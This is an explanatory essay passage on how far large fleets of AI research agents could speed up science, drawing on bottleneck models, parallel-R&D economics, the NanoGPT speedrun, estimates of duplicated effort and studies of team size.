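A lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. At θ = 1, a laboratory's overall output is the ordinary average of its output on each task, so strength at one task can make up for weakness at another. At θ = −1, overall output is the harmonic mean, which depends mostly on the weakest tasks. Jones gave an example in a talk, which appears in the San Francisco Fed's *Benjamin F. Jones* (2026). If a laboratory becomes infinitely good at half of its tasks and stays the same at the other half, its progress only doubles.

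Jones and Mohammad Ahmadpoor had earlier estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields and found a median of about −1. They compared teams of people, so the figure might be different for people working with AI.

For a worked case, Jones supposes that machines start with half of the tasks and a third of the spending, and that θ is −1. The formula then simplifies to

1 / ( (2 − h)/(3√m) + 2h/3 )²

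If AI takes over half of the human tasks and machines become 100 times as productive, the first term is 0.05 and the second is 0.333. Their sum is 0.383, so progress becomes 6.8 times as fast. The table gives the result for other cases.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Machines 10 times as productive | 100 times | Infinitely productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 3.4 | 4 |
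| 50% | 4.1 | 6.8 | 9 |
| 90% | 14 | 59 | 225 |

Under these assumptions, AI can't make progress ten times as fast unless it takes over slightly more than half of the human tasks, however capable it is. If AI improves only half of the machine tasks, because the rest depend on equipment such as telescopes and particle accelerators, the figure of 2.25 falls to 1.44. Jones expects much larger gains in pure mathematics or software design, where nearly every task consists of thinking, than in drug development.

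His model measures progress per dollar and ignores the order of the tasks, so it may be too optimistic about steps that consist of waiting. The 2.25 is the product of two factors of 1.5. The first arises because the machine tasks no longer hold up the others. The second arises because the laboratory can spend its savings on more people, who complete 1.5 times as many human tasks. But more money wouldn't make a patient's lungs respond sooner. If all the remaining tasks consisted of such waiting, the second factor would disappear and progress would be only 1.5 times as fast.

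### Eight robots at once

An experiment with robots shows how much parallel testing can help when each test takes time to run on physical equipment. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, cameras, a computer with one graphics processor, and an AI agent that writes code. The agents developed control programs for tasks such as pushing a T-shaped block onto a target and inserting a pin into a 4-millimetre hole.

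First, with some human feedback, agents wrote tools that put the objects back after each attempt and checked whether it had succeeded. After that, people no longer had to supervise the attempts. Each agent tested its own hypotheses on its own robot, and no agent was in charge of the others. The agents shared code and results through Git, a system for tracking versions of software, and copied or merged whatever had worked at other stations.

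Xiao and colleagues compared fleets of one, four and eight stations. With eight stations instead of one, the time to full success at pushing the block fell from about five hours to two, and the time to near-perfect success with the pins fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Eight times as many robots and agents therefore reached these results two to three times as fast.

As the fleet grew, each robot was active for a smaller share of the time, while the graphics processors were busier. The agents spent more time summarising one another's work and less time operating their robots. Their use of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, grew per minute roughly in line with the number of agents up to four, but much faster at eight. The total number of tokens needed for success rose far more steeply than the time needed fell.

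In one pin-insertion run, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few produced most of the improvement. The best, a training rule that kept the robot's behaviour close to earlier examples, raised the average success rate by 10.8 percentage points. A later adjustment to the amount of data in each training step added only 0.9 points. The most successful program came from a chain of ideas that agents had developed one after another. The experiment does not show whether they could have found the later ideas without the earlier ones, or how much of the lost speed was due to waiting rather than coordination.

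### Ways to shorten the path

A laboratory can shorten the critical path if its agents think faster. Suppose the 200 hours in the earlier example include 100 hours of thinking and writing code and 100 hours of waiting for experiments. Agents that think and write code ten times as fast would reduce the path to 110 hours, which no number of extra copies at the original speed could do. Even infinitely fast agents would need 100 hours unless they also found quicker experiments. The researchers Forethought interviewed thought AI could make experiments somewhat quicker by designing them better and running them at a smaller scale.

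Another way is to start an experiment before knowing whether it will be needed. Imagine a project with 20 yes-or-no questions, where answering each one takes a week and determines the next question. Running one experiment at a time, the laboratory takes 20 weeks. With three at a time, it can test the current question and both questions that might follow, so it gets two useful answers a week and finishes in ten weeks. With 31 at a time, it can cover five questions a week and finish in four weeks. Finishing in two weeks requires 1,023 experiments at once, and finishing in one week requires more than a million.

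Nearly all of those experiments answer questions that never come up. Good scientific judgement can greatly reduce the number of copies needed. If the agents can predict each answer correctly 90% of the time, they can run just the five experiments along the most likely path and get an average of about 4.1 useful answers a week.

Testing every branch also requires a list of the branches, which can be too long to store. Trammell considers a company that tries to avoid research by testing every possible version of an AI model with 10 trillion parameters. Even if each parameter could only be 0 or 1, storing all the versions with present technology would require a structure so big that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

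Simulators can replace some of the slow physical steps. Trammell suggests that a sufficiently accurate simulator of a factory would let engineers test many improvements in parallel. But those improvements must also work in the real factory. When Xiao and colleagues first gave the block-pushing task to three different AI agents, all three solved it in a simulation, but two failed with a real robot. The simulation had not reproduced how friction and the movements of the robot and block varied between attempts. Factory engineers would probably still have to test the best designs on the factory floor, though they might need far fewer rounds of tests.

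### Slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland argue in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* that having faster researchers, and more of them, would make a great difference even with no extra computing power. They imagine three AI companies that can each use the same total amount of computing, equal to 10 million H100 chips (a type of AI processor) running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
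|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median of a leading AI company | Like a leading AI company that has hired rapidly | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

NormalCorp is a hypothetical future AI company with human staff. AutomatedCorp is the same company after AI has taken over its research. It has 200,000 agents that each think 50 times as fast as a person, so they would do 50 years of work in one calendar year.

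Most people would expect SlowCorp to achieve much less than NormalCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of a year or less. Since AutomatedCorp has a similar advantage over NormalCorp, they expect it to progress at least ten times as fast as NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times. Anyone who thinks slower researchers would greatly reduce progress but faster ones would hardly increase it has to explain why the present speed of human researchers is special.

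The argument depends much more on the workers' speed than on their number. A reply in the comments on *Slow corporations* assumes that progress grows only as the number of workers to the power of 0.4. Having 50 times as many workers then helps about as much as making the original workers five times as fast, while the agents' extra speed counts as a factor of 50.

However, the comparison sets aside how long experiments take. Given 50 years, AutomatedCorp could spend five on a single training run. The real company would have to fit that run into about five weeks by using far more chips at once, which might not be possible. During a one-day experiment, its agents could do 50 days' worth of human thinking. One commenter suspected that this extra thinking would soon stop improving the design of the next experiment.

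Another critic objected that SlowCorp is a misleading comparison. It would have 625,000 chips per researcher, and today's methods would not suit so much computing power and so little labour. A company that had always worked this way would have automated much of its testing and designed training runs that finish in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but nobody can say by how much, so we can learn little about AutomatedCorp from the example. This seems a serious weakness, since the argument is persuasive mostly because SlowCorp appears so helpless.

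Another commenter thought the disagreement was about the shape of research. If the tree of discoveries is deep and narrow, each discovery depends on the previous one, and extra workers hardly help. If it is wide, researchers can usually find a way around a slow step if they have enough computing power to try the alternatives. The commenter suggested building simple models of such trees instead of relying on intuition. Someone replied sceptically and recommended looking at how much AI research already happens in parallel and at what economists have found in other fields.

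The two sides disagree about the ratio of total work to the critical path, which limits how much faster many agents can finish a project than one agent could. A project with 10,000 agent-hours of work can go up to 50 times as fast if its critical path is 200 hours, but at most twice as fast if the path is 5,000 hours. A toy model could not settle which ratio is closer to the truth. That would require finding out which past discoveries depended on which others.

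### The NanoGPT speedrun

Some of the best evidence on this comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of performance as quickly as possible on eight H100 chips. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied the 77 records that 36 contributors set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, the contributors cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes (about 86 seconds), a 31-fold speed-up. By May 2026, the record had fallen to 81.2 seconds, according to *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026).

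Contributors published these improvements one after another, but may not have had to find them in that order. If two changes each make training 1.1 times as fast alone, and 1.21 times as fast together, they are separable, and two people could have found them at the same time. But if the second change has no effect without the first, someone had to find the first before anyone could see that the second helped.

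Some of the changes depended on earlier ones. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (2025) lists the third record as the one that introduced Muon, a new method for adjusting a model's weights during training. The fourth record improved Muon, and the sixth divided Muon's extra computation among the chips, so both had to come after the third. The seventh record did not require Muon, since it came from installing a newer version of PyTorch, a standard software library.

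Many of the other ideas were available from outside the contest. METR attributes a 6.7-fold speed-up to ideas that contributors took directly from papers or software libraries, a threefold speed-up to ideas they adapted, and a 1.6-fold speed-up to ideas they invented. Multiplied together, these factors give roughly the total speed-up. A larger group could have tried many of the existing ideas at once. It would still have had to wait for some of them, such as a library for computing attention that came out during the contest and made training about 30% faster. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records, but inventions made up a third of the records after that.

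Nobody seems to have tested systematically which improvements work without which others. Rupesh Srivastava came closest in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed* (2025), where he rearranged the early changes to compare Muon with an older method on a modern model. Training took 6 minutes 7 seconds with Muon and 10 minutes 15 seconds without it, so it was about 1.7 times as fast with Muon. The record that introduced Muon was only about 1.3 times as fast as the one before. Muon may work better in combination with the later changes, but other people had also improved Muon in the meantime, and Srivastava's two models differed in a couple of other settings. He warns that the parts of a model interact, so changing one at a time doesn't fully show their effects.

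*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* reports that contributors to a parallel contest with a larger model adopted most of these improvements in essentially one step. People can therefore apply the changes all at once after somebody has found them, but they may still have had to find them in sequence.

An experiment outside the speedrun gives some evidence that improvements can be developed separately. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured several improvements to language-model training, first separately and then in combination. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold saving in computing power, but the actual saving was 7.9-fold. The improvements therefore overlapped, and each saved less when the others were present. If most of them had been useless until an earlier one was in place, the combination would have saved more than predicted. A few pairs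 could still have had to come in order, because the overall figure doesn't show how each pair interacted.

Trammell proposes measuring the limits of parallel work directly by giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a problem such as the speedrun and comparing how much progress they make in a fixed time.

One training run for each of the 77 improvements would take less than 12 hours in total, while the contest took 22 months to produce them. Contributors also ran many tests that are not in the list of records, including tests of ideas that failed. But much of the 22 months must have gone into thinking of ideas and writing code, which faster agents could shorten even if every improvement depended on the one before.

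## Duplicated work and diminishing returns to more researchers

In a laboratory with 10,000 agents, some will add nothing because another agent is doing the same work. Economists rarely observe this duplication directly. They estimate how much faster knowledge grows when more people do research. If growth increases less than proportionally with the number of researchers, the shortfall includes duplicated work and other losses.

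### Jones's equation

Most of these estimates use a version of an equation from Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*:

dA/dt = θ · L^λ · A^φ

where:

- A is the stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is how fast it grows
- L is the number of researchers
- λ, the parallelization penalty, measures how far progress speeds up when more researchers work at the same time
- φ measures how existing knowledge affects the search for more
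- θ is a constant that sets the overall pace (it has nothing to do with the θ in Benjamin Jones's model of bottlenecks).

If φ is positive, earlier discoveries make new ones easier. If it is negative, researchers have already made the easy discoveries and the remaining ones are harder.

Multiplying L by 50 speeds up progress by a factor of 50^λ, which is 4.8 if λ is 0.4 and 15.5 if λ is 0.7. Calling λ a "penalty" is a little confusing, because a lower λ means a larger loss.

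| Number of researchers | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 0.7 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 1.6 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 50 times as many | 2.2 | 4.8 | 15.5 | 50 |
| 1,000 times as many | 4.0 | 15.8 | 126 | 1,000 |

In Romer's earlier model, λ and φ are both 1, so the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of researchers. Jones objected that the history of industrial economies contradicts this. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) uses American figures that illustrate his objection. From 1948 to 2014, research effort grew by about 5% a year, or nearly thirtyfold overall. Productivity, meaning the output from a given amount of labour and capital, grew by an average of only 1.4% a year. Under Romer's model, the growth rate of productivity should also have risen nearly thirtyfold.

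Unlike Amdahl's formula, Jones's equation sets no upper limit on how much adding researchers can speed up progress. Even at λ = 0.4, a million times as many researchers would make progress 251 times as fast. Nobody has data to test such a prediction, since a thirtyfold increase took the United States 66 years. Using the equation to forecast the effect of a sudden thousandfold increase means extrapolating far beyond the data.

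### Stepping on toes

Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the loss from duplicated research the "stepping on toes" effect. The duplication can be accidental, as when two researchers unaware of each other discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or intentional, as when several firms race to patent a faster computer chip. Each firm in a race considers what it might win but ignores the effort that its success would make worthless for the others. In their model, if firms took this into account, the share of output that goes to research would fall by a fraction 1 − λ, or by half if λ is 0.5. A laboratory that owns all its agents has no reason to race them against each other for a patent, but it may still be racing other laboratories.

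Researchers have long duplicated each other's work by accident. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that such independent discoveries are the normal pattern in science. He and Elinor Barber had studied 264 of them. In 179 cases two people or groups made the same discovery, in 51 cases three did, and in two cases nine did. Merton argued that once the necessary earlier results exist, several people are likely to see the next step. If so, adding more people at that point would not make the discovery happen much sooner.

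A list of such cases cannot show what fraction of all discoveries they make up. Michaël Bikard built a database of "twin discoveries" by looking for pairs of papers that later papers cite together in the same brackets. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that this method finds a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and both are cited by at least three papers whose full text is available, so the database is not much use for estimating how often independent discovery happens. It also leaves out duplicated work by researchers who abandoned a project when somebody else published first.

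### Estimates of λ

If progress is proportional to research spending raised to the power λ, the last dollar brings λ times as much progress as the average dollar, so economists can estimate λ by comparing the two. Jones and Williams do this for the United States, where industrial research cost about 2.2% of business output and productivity grew by 1.25% a year. On average, each percentage point of output spent on research therefore came with 0.57 points of growth. Studies that compare industries suggest that one more point spent on research would add at least 0.30 points of growth. Dividing 0.30 by 0.57 gives a λ of about 0.5. Jones and Williams treat this as a lower bound because they chose cautious values for both the return on research and the amount of it.

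Other estimates are lower. Samuel Kortum estimated about 0.2 from patent data, but Jones and Williams distrusted that data because patent numbers showed no clear trend for most of the twentieth century. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many published estimates and also found an average of around 0.2, with some evidence of publication bias. At that value, 50 times as many researchers would make progress only slightly more than twice as fast. But the estimates tended to be higher when economists measured research by labour or used instrumental variables, a statistical technique for separating causes from effects.

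Erdil and colleagues estimated λ at 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08, for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured research effort by the number of tests that contributors ran each day on a shared platform, and progress by how much less computing power the program needed to play equally well. Stockfish's development resembles a laboratory of AI agents more closely than the American economy does, since contributors test many small changes to the same software in parallel. However, the estimate describes the effect of running more tests, which may differ from the effect of adding more people with ideas. Contributors may also have run more tests when the program seemed easy to improve.

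Erdil and colleagues had only one figure for the overall rate of progress in each of four areas of software, including computer vision. Their central estimates of λ for these areas ranged from 1.3 to 2.1. A λ above 1 would mean that researchers become more productive as others join them. But the 90% intervals ran from as low as 0.2 to as high as 11, so these estimates provide hardly any information about duplication. λ also need not be the same in every field. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of the economic effects of AI, has separate λs for computer hardware and software research.

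### Harder ideas and weaker recruits

The main reason for the wide range is that the number of researchers and the stock of knowledge have usually grown together. If both sides of Jones's equation are divided by A, the growth rate of knowledge is θ · L^λ · A^(φ − 1). This stays constant only if the benefit of having more researchers exactly offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas, which requires

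λ × (growth rate of L) = (1 − φ) × (growth rate of A)

With the American growth rates of 5.15% and 1.41%, λ must be 0.27 times 1 − φ, which many pairs of values satisfy. For example, λ could be 1 and φ could be −2.65, so that researchers never duplicate each other's work but ideas quickly get harder to find. Or λ could be 0.4 and φ could be −0.46, with much more duplication and a slower increase in difficulty. Both pairs fit the same history of steady growth. But if 50 times as many researchers started work tomorrow, progress would at first be 50 times as fast with the first pair and 4.8 times as fast with the second.

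To distinguish between these cases, economists need periods in which research effort grew unusually fast or slowly. In the American data, the correlation between research effort and productivity is 0.974, where 1 would mean that they moved together perfectly. Erdil and colleagues calculate that the 67 years of data therefore contain about as much information on λ as three independent observations. Their best estimate is 1.33, with a standard error of 0.82, so they cannot rule out zero. Research effort and productivity moved together much less closely for Stockfish, so the estimate for chess is more precise.

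Growth can also lower the average quality of researchers, because a field that has already hired the best people will probably recruit less able ones next. Suppose that λ is 0.7 for equally good researchers, and that a field grows tenfold while its average researcher becomes half as productive. The effective workforce is then only five times as large, and progress is 5^0.7, or about 3.1, times as fast. An economist who counted heads would see ten times as many researchers making 3.1 times as much progress and conclude that λ was 0.49.

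Spending is also an imperfect measure of research effort, because when firms compete for a limited number of researchers, part of any extra money goes to higher pay. Economists can correct for this by dividing spending by wages, but Erdil and colleagues warn that the correction may not fully account for the lower productivity of new recruits. A low estimate of λ can therefore reflect expensive or less able researchers as well as duplicated work. Copies of an AI model don't become less able as their number grows, so estimates from human research may overstate this part of the loss for AI workers.

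### When duplication is worth paying for

Some duplication is useful. If nobody knows which approach to a problem will work, a laboratory can try several at once, even though it will need only one. Nelson (1959) modeled this mathematically in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, a RAND Corporation study for the US Air Force. He concluded that parallel projects make most sense in the early, cheap stages of development. They are especially useful when the Air Force wants a large technical advance, is very unsure which approach is best, and can build prototypes for a small fraction of the cost of the whole system.

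Suppose that each approach to a problem has a 5% chance of success, and that the approaches succeed or fail independently. The chance that 20 approaches all fail is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one succeeds 64% of the time. The nth attempt matters only if the previous n − 1 fail, so it raises the overall chance of success by 5% × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. If success is worth $100 million and each attempt costs $2 million, making 18 attempts at once gives the highest expected profit. If each attempt costs only $100,000, the best number is 77.

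Scherer (2007), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, reached similar conclusions with more detailed models. A laboratory should support more approaches when success is worth more and when each approach is less likely to succeed. In the example with $2 million attempts, a laboratory whose approaches each had a 50% chance of success should try only five. Scherer also considered projects that differ mainly in how valuable their results are, with a few worth far more than the rest, and found that the best number of attempts there also rises as the cost of each one falls. Cheap AI agents should therefore encourage more parallel attempts, except where each attempt also needs something expensive, such as a clinical trial.

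A laboratory can also combine parallel and sequential attempts, which Scherer found more profitable. The table shows four ways to make up to 20 attempts, with the laboratory stopping after any round that produces a success.

| Attempts per round | Longest possible search | Average number of attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 round | 20 | 64% |
| 10 | 2 rounds | 16 | 64% |
| 5 | 4 rounds | 14.2 | 64% |
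| 1 | 20 rounds | 12.8 | 64% |

Splitting the search into two rounds saves four attempts on average. Going from two rounds to twenty saves only about three more and could take ten times as long. Scherer likewise found that profits changed little when he allowed more than two rounds. If attempts use few resources and speed matters, one or two large rounds will usually be best.

Competing firms may still duplicate too much research. In the probability model of *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research*, uncertainty justifies some duplication, but too many firms enter the race and together they duplicate more work than is best for society.

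### A hundred copies with ten ideas

Parallel attempts are much less useful when they resemble one another. If a hundred independent attempts each have a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 99%. If a hundred agents think of only ten distinct approaches between them, and an approach that fails for one agent fails for all, the chance is 40%, the same as for ten agents who each try a different approach.

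That is the worst case, because a good approach can also fail through a mistake. Suppose 10% of approaches are sound and an agent carries out a sound approach correctly half the time, so a single attempt still has a 5% chance of success. If ten agents try each of ten approaches, at least one of them will almost certainly carry out any sound approach correctly. The chance of success is then 65%, compared with 40% if one agent tries each approach, provided the laboratory can recognise the success. Having the hundred agents each try a different approach would still be much better.

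Agents can choose the same approach even if they don't think alike. If 100 agents each pick one of 100 approaches at random, they will try only about 63 of them on average. Someone with a single list can avoid this duplication by assigning each agent a different approach. An economy of independent firms has no one to do this, and Gabrovski considers it very implausible that so many firms could agree on how to divide so many projects.

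The overlap can be far worse when the agents agree about which approach looks best. *If You Had One Shot* (Arora, Hasan and Miles, 2025) questions the conventional assumption that many experimenters who decide independently will try a wide range of approaches. If each has only one attempt and wants to maximise its own chance of success, they may all pick the approach that looks most promising. A single organisation with a hundred attempts has good reason to spread them out, because it gains nothing from repeating the same failure. This is an argument for a small amount of central direction.

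Researchers still disagree about how similar language models' ideas are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reports that language models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests, both within a single model and across different ones. In its best-known example, many models wrote metaphors about time, and the answers appeared to form two clusters, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. If their research ideas were just as similar, a laboratory could not avoid duplicated work by using several models instead of one.

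Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined these results. They plotted the metaphors, applied clustering methods and had a language model label what each metaphor compared time to, but they did not find two clusters. They also criticised the original baseline, which compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated requests. Two answers about time will resemble each other more than either resembles an answer about cooking, even if their writers are very imaginative. They attribute much of the reported similarity to this, although some of the effect remains, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

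*Artificial Hivemind* had concluded that developers would need to change how they train models, because changes at the time of use were inadequate. Schaeffer and colleagues found instead that different prompting reliably made answers more varied. This is encouraging for laboratories, which can easily give each agent different instructions. But neither group's metaphors can show how many distinct approaches 100 agents would find to a scientific problem. Two research proposals can describe the same experiment in very different words, and a proposal may differ from the rest because it is bad.

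### Do AI workers deserve a larger penalty?

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimated how quickly AI could go from performing 20% of human tasks to all of them. His best guess for λ was 0.7. In a review, Trent Kannegieter argued that λ should be far lower. He noted that Davidson had cited a study by Besiroglu for this value, but that the study's estimates for machine learning were only 0.02 to 0.13. He also expected AI research to be unusually wasteful, because inexperienced investors would fund hopeless projects and rival companies and countries would duplicate each other's work.

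Davidson conceded that his penalty might be too small, but gave reasons to distrust very low estimates of λ. When he chose how fast research investment would grow, he was mostly thinking about how fast the number of researchers could grow, so an estimate based on spending would be inappropriate for his model because it would count rising salaries as a parallelization penalty. He added that the average quality of AI workers would not fall as their number increased. Both points are sound, since rising salaries and falling average quality are losses that come from hiring people. But they don't show that λ is as high as 0.7 for AI, and copies that think alike could lose more to duplication than people do.

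Kannegieter's point about rivalry is also only partly right. One commenter suggested that AI systems could share knowledge so quickly that they would resemble a single giant researcher. Kannegieter replied that Microsoft and Google still wouldn't merge their systems, so the companies would keep duplicating each other's work. Another commenter objected that secretive companies and uninformed investors are common in many industries. This objection seems right, because estimates of λ from those industries already include the resulting waste. Kannegieter would need to show that AI is worse than other fields, and the commenter granted only that it has more hype. Rivalry between companies also doesn't limit what one company can achieve with its own agents.

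Davidson replied that a severe penalty could increase the speed-up from AI researchers, because a company can use its computing power to run fewer copies at a higher speed. Suppose ten AI researchers who each think 100 times as fast as a person replace 1,000 equally able people. The total amount of thinking is the same, but far fewer workers get in each other's way. By Jones's equation, progress becomes 100^(1 − λ) times as fast, which is four times if λ is 0.7 and 63 times if it is 0.1. This holds only if experiments speed up too and the hardware can run a copy that fast.

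Kannegieter tested how much the disagreement mattered by changing λ in Davidson's model. With Davidson's other best guesses unchanged, lowering λ from 0.7 to 0.1 moved the most likely date for full automation from 2040 to 2045. A commenter found a delay of only two years with more aggressive assumptions, and three years with the commenter's own assumptions. These delays are small for such a large change, partly because progress in the model also comes from spending more on training AI, which λ does not affect.

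But the test measures when AI will be able to do all human tasks, and people still do much of the research before that date. It does not measure how useful a very large AI workforce would be afterwards. At that stage λ matters much more. A thousand times as many researchers, working at the same speed, would make progress 126 times as fast if λ is 0.7, but only twice as fast if it is 0.1.

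## Why human research organisations need managers, and which reasons apply to AI

The estimates of λ do not separate duplicated work from the effort that researchers spend on coordinating. Human organisations employ managers to reduce both. If AI agents needed one manager for every ten workers, a laboratory with 10,000 workers would need 1,000 managers. But several of the reasons for having managers are specific to people, who take years to train and have careers to look after. These reasons may not apply to copies of an AI model.

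### Communication

Fred Brooks argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now known as Brooks's law. He had led the development of an operating system at IBM in the 1960s, and the project ran late. Newcomers produce little at first, and experienced developers have to stop work to train them. Someone also has to divide the work again, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. If everyone must coordinate with everyone else, a team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 channels of communication, one for each pair. Ten people have 45 channels, and 1,000 people have 499,500.

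A hierarchy removes nearly all of these channels. Suppose 1,000 workers report to 100 managers, who report to ten senior managers, who report to one head. The organisation has 1,110 channels, and nobody deals regularly with more than 11 people. But it has to pay 111 managers, and a message between workers under different senior managers passes through five of them.

Each manager can delay or distort the message. The economist Oliver Williamson argued in 1967 that this loss of control limits the size of firms. If each level carries out 90% of what the level above intended, the workers in this example, who are three steps below the head, carry out 73% of what the head intended. With six steps, they carry out 53%.

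AI agents avoid some of these problems. A new copy starts with all the model's knowledge and can read the project's notes in seconds, so it needs little training from colleagues. A lead agent can also send the same written instructions directly to 1,000 others. Reading their reports is harder, because 500 words from each agent adds up to half a million. The lead could have other agents summarise the reports first, but that would bring back a layer of management, and the summaries might leave out something important.

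### When another worker lowers total output

Amdahl's law allows extra workers to be useless but never harmful. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, describes an extension that he calls the Universal Scalability Law. It gives the output of N workers, relative to one worker, as

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

where α measures contention, the time that workers lose waiting for something they share, and β measures coherency, the cost of keeping every worker's information consistent with everyone else's. If β is zero, the formula is the same as Amdahl's law, with α as the sequential share of the work. The last term contains N(N − 1), which is twice the number of channels between N workers, so it grows roughly with the square of their number. Output is highest when N is √((1 − α)/β) and falls after that.

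The table shows relative output when α is 0.05.

| Workers | β = 0 | β = 0.0001 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| 31 | 12.4 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 14.4 | 6.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 6.6 | 0.95 |

With β at 0.001, output peaks near 31 workers, who produce nine times as much as one. A hundred workers produce only about six times as much as one, and 1,000 produce slightly less than one. Reducing communication overhead tenfold moves the peak only to 97 workers, because the peak depends on the square root of β. For output to keep rising up to 10,000 workers, β would have to be about one hundred-millionth.

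These values of α and β are only examples. According to Wide Awake Developers (2018), a software blog, Gunther based his law on performance measurements of many machines. He says that it also contains Brooks's law, and compares the extra delay to the delay in a kitchen where experienced cooks must stop to talk to new ones. But β can change in an organisation, since people can decide whom to talk to. The law describes a group in which every member has to stay consistent with every other. Faster reading would lower β for AI agents, but a very large team would also need a structure in which most pairs of agents never have to exchange anything.

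### Do people in larger software teams produce less?

Open-source software projects keep a public record of who changed what, so researchers have used them to measure how output depends on team size. Two research groups reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, studied 164 software projects, comparing the number of active developers in each five-day period with the number of changes submitted. On average, output grew as the number of developers to the power of 4/3, so doubling the number of developers multiplied output by 2.5. They suggested that this happens because developers stimulate each other's work, or because a larger group is more likely to include one of the few people who contribute an enormous amount. The second effect would help less with copies of one model, which all have the same ability.

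Ingo Scholtes and colleagues then studied 58 projects with more than 30,000 contributors in total. They counted everyone who had contributed in the past 295 days as part of the team, and measured output by how much text each active developer changed in a week. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (Maillart and Sornette, 2016) reports that this output scaled with team size to the power of −0.36, falling 22% with each doubling. (Maximilien Ringelmann was a French engineer who found that individuals became less productive as their group grew.) Maillart and Sornette replied that Scholtes had chosen only projects with more than 50 developers, whereas the gains they had found faded above 30 to 50. They also objected to averages, which can mislead when a few people do most of the work.

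The choice of projects explains only part of the disagreement. Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, applied each group's method to the other's projects. With Sornette's method, 55 of Scholtes's 58 projects showed output growing faster than team size. With Scholtes's method, 130 of Sornette's 159 projects showed output growing more slowly than team size. Sornette's method left out periods without a statistically significant trend, which removed many weak effects. Scholtes's method was sensitive to the first months of a project, when a small team may upload a lot of code it wrote earlier and so appear very productive. Correcting both problems narrowed the gap but did not close it.

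Another weakness of Sornette's approach is that it counts developers as active only if they submit a change during those five days. A busy week will therefore have more active developers and more changes even if team size doesn't affect anyone's productivity.

Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) provide better evidence in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, although Scholtes was one of them. They selected 201 projects with 2 to 1,711 members, so that neither small nor large teams dominated the sample, and excluded unusually large changes such as code imports. They compared eight measures of output, most of which agreed closely. For teams with similar patterns of collaboration, doubling the number of members reduced output per member by 22% to 30%. Total output therefore rose by 40% to 56%, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6 if the amount of code is a fair measure of progress.

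Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in productivity. Adding two measures of how people worked together raised this to nearly half. Developers were much less productive in teams where they often edited somebody else's code. An AI laboratory might therefore gain more from giving each agent its own part of the code than from finding the ideal number of agents.

### Team size and original work

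A team can write a great deal of code, or many papers, without changing its field. Wu, Wang and Evans (2017), in *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, looked at this in more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. (The final version appeared in *Nature* in 2019.) Their measure of disruption uses later citations. If later papers cite a paper without citing the earlier work it built on, it has probably replaced that work as a starting point. If they cite both, it has probably extended it. The measure is

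D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

where a is the number of later papers that cite only the paper, b is the number that cite both the paper and its references, and c is the number that cite only the references. It runs from −1 for work that purely develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that completely displaces them.

As team size rose from one to fifty, disruption fell by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. Single authors were as likely as teams of five to write a paper among the 5% most cited, but their papers were 72% more likely to be among the 5% most disruptive. Ten-person teams wrote highly cited papers more often, but those papers rarely disrupted their fields.

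Large teams may produce less disruptive papers partly because they work on different kinds of problems, but nearly two-thirds of the effect remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same author and took account of their subjects. Critics have also questioned the measure of disruption. Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that the relationship still holds after allowing for the number of references, citations and historical time. They add that counting citations for only five years can make large teams look more disruptive, because disruptive work by small teams may take a decade or more to gain attention.

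It is unclear whether large teams of AI agents would also be less disruptive than small ones. Large human teams may be less disruptive because they need steady funding and cannot risk failure. Consistent with this, small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. Agents have no reputations to protect, but the people who pay for 10,000 of them may well want predictable results. Large teams may also find it harder to agree on an unusual idea. A laboratory could avoid this by letting single agents or small groups choose their own directions and assigning more agents only after an idea has worked.

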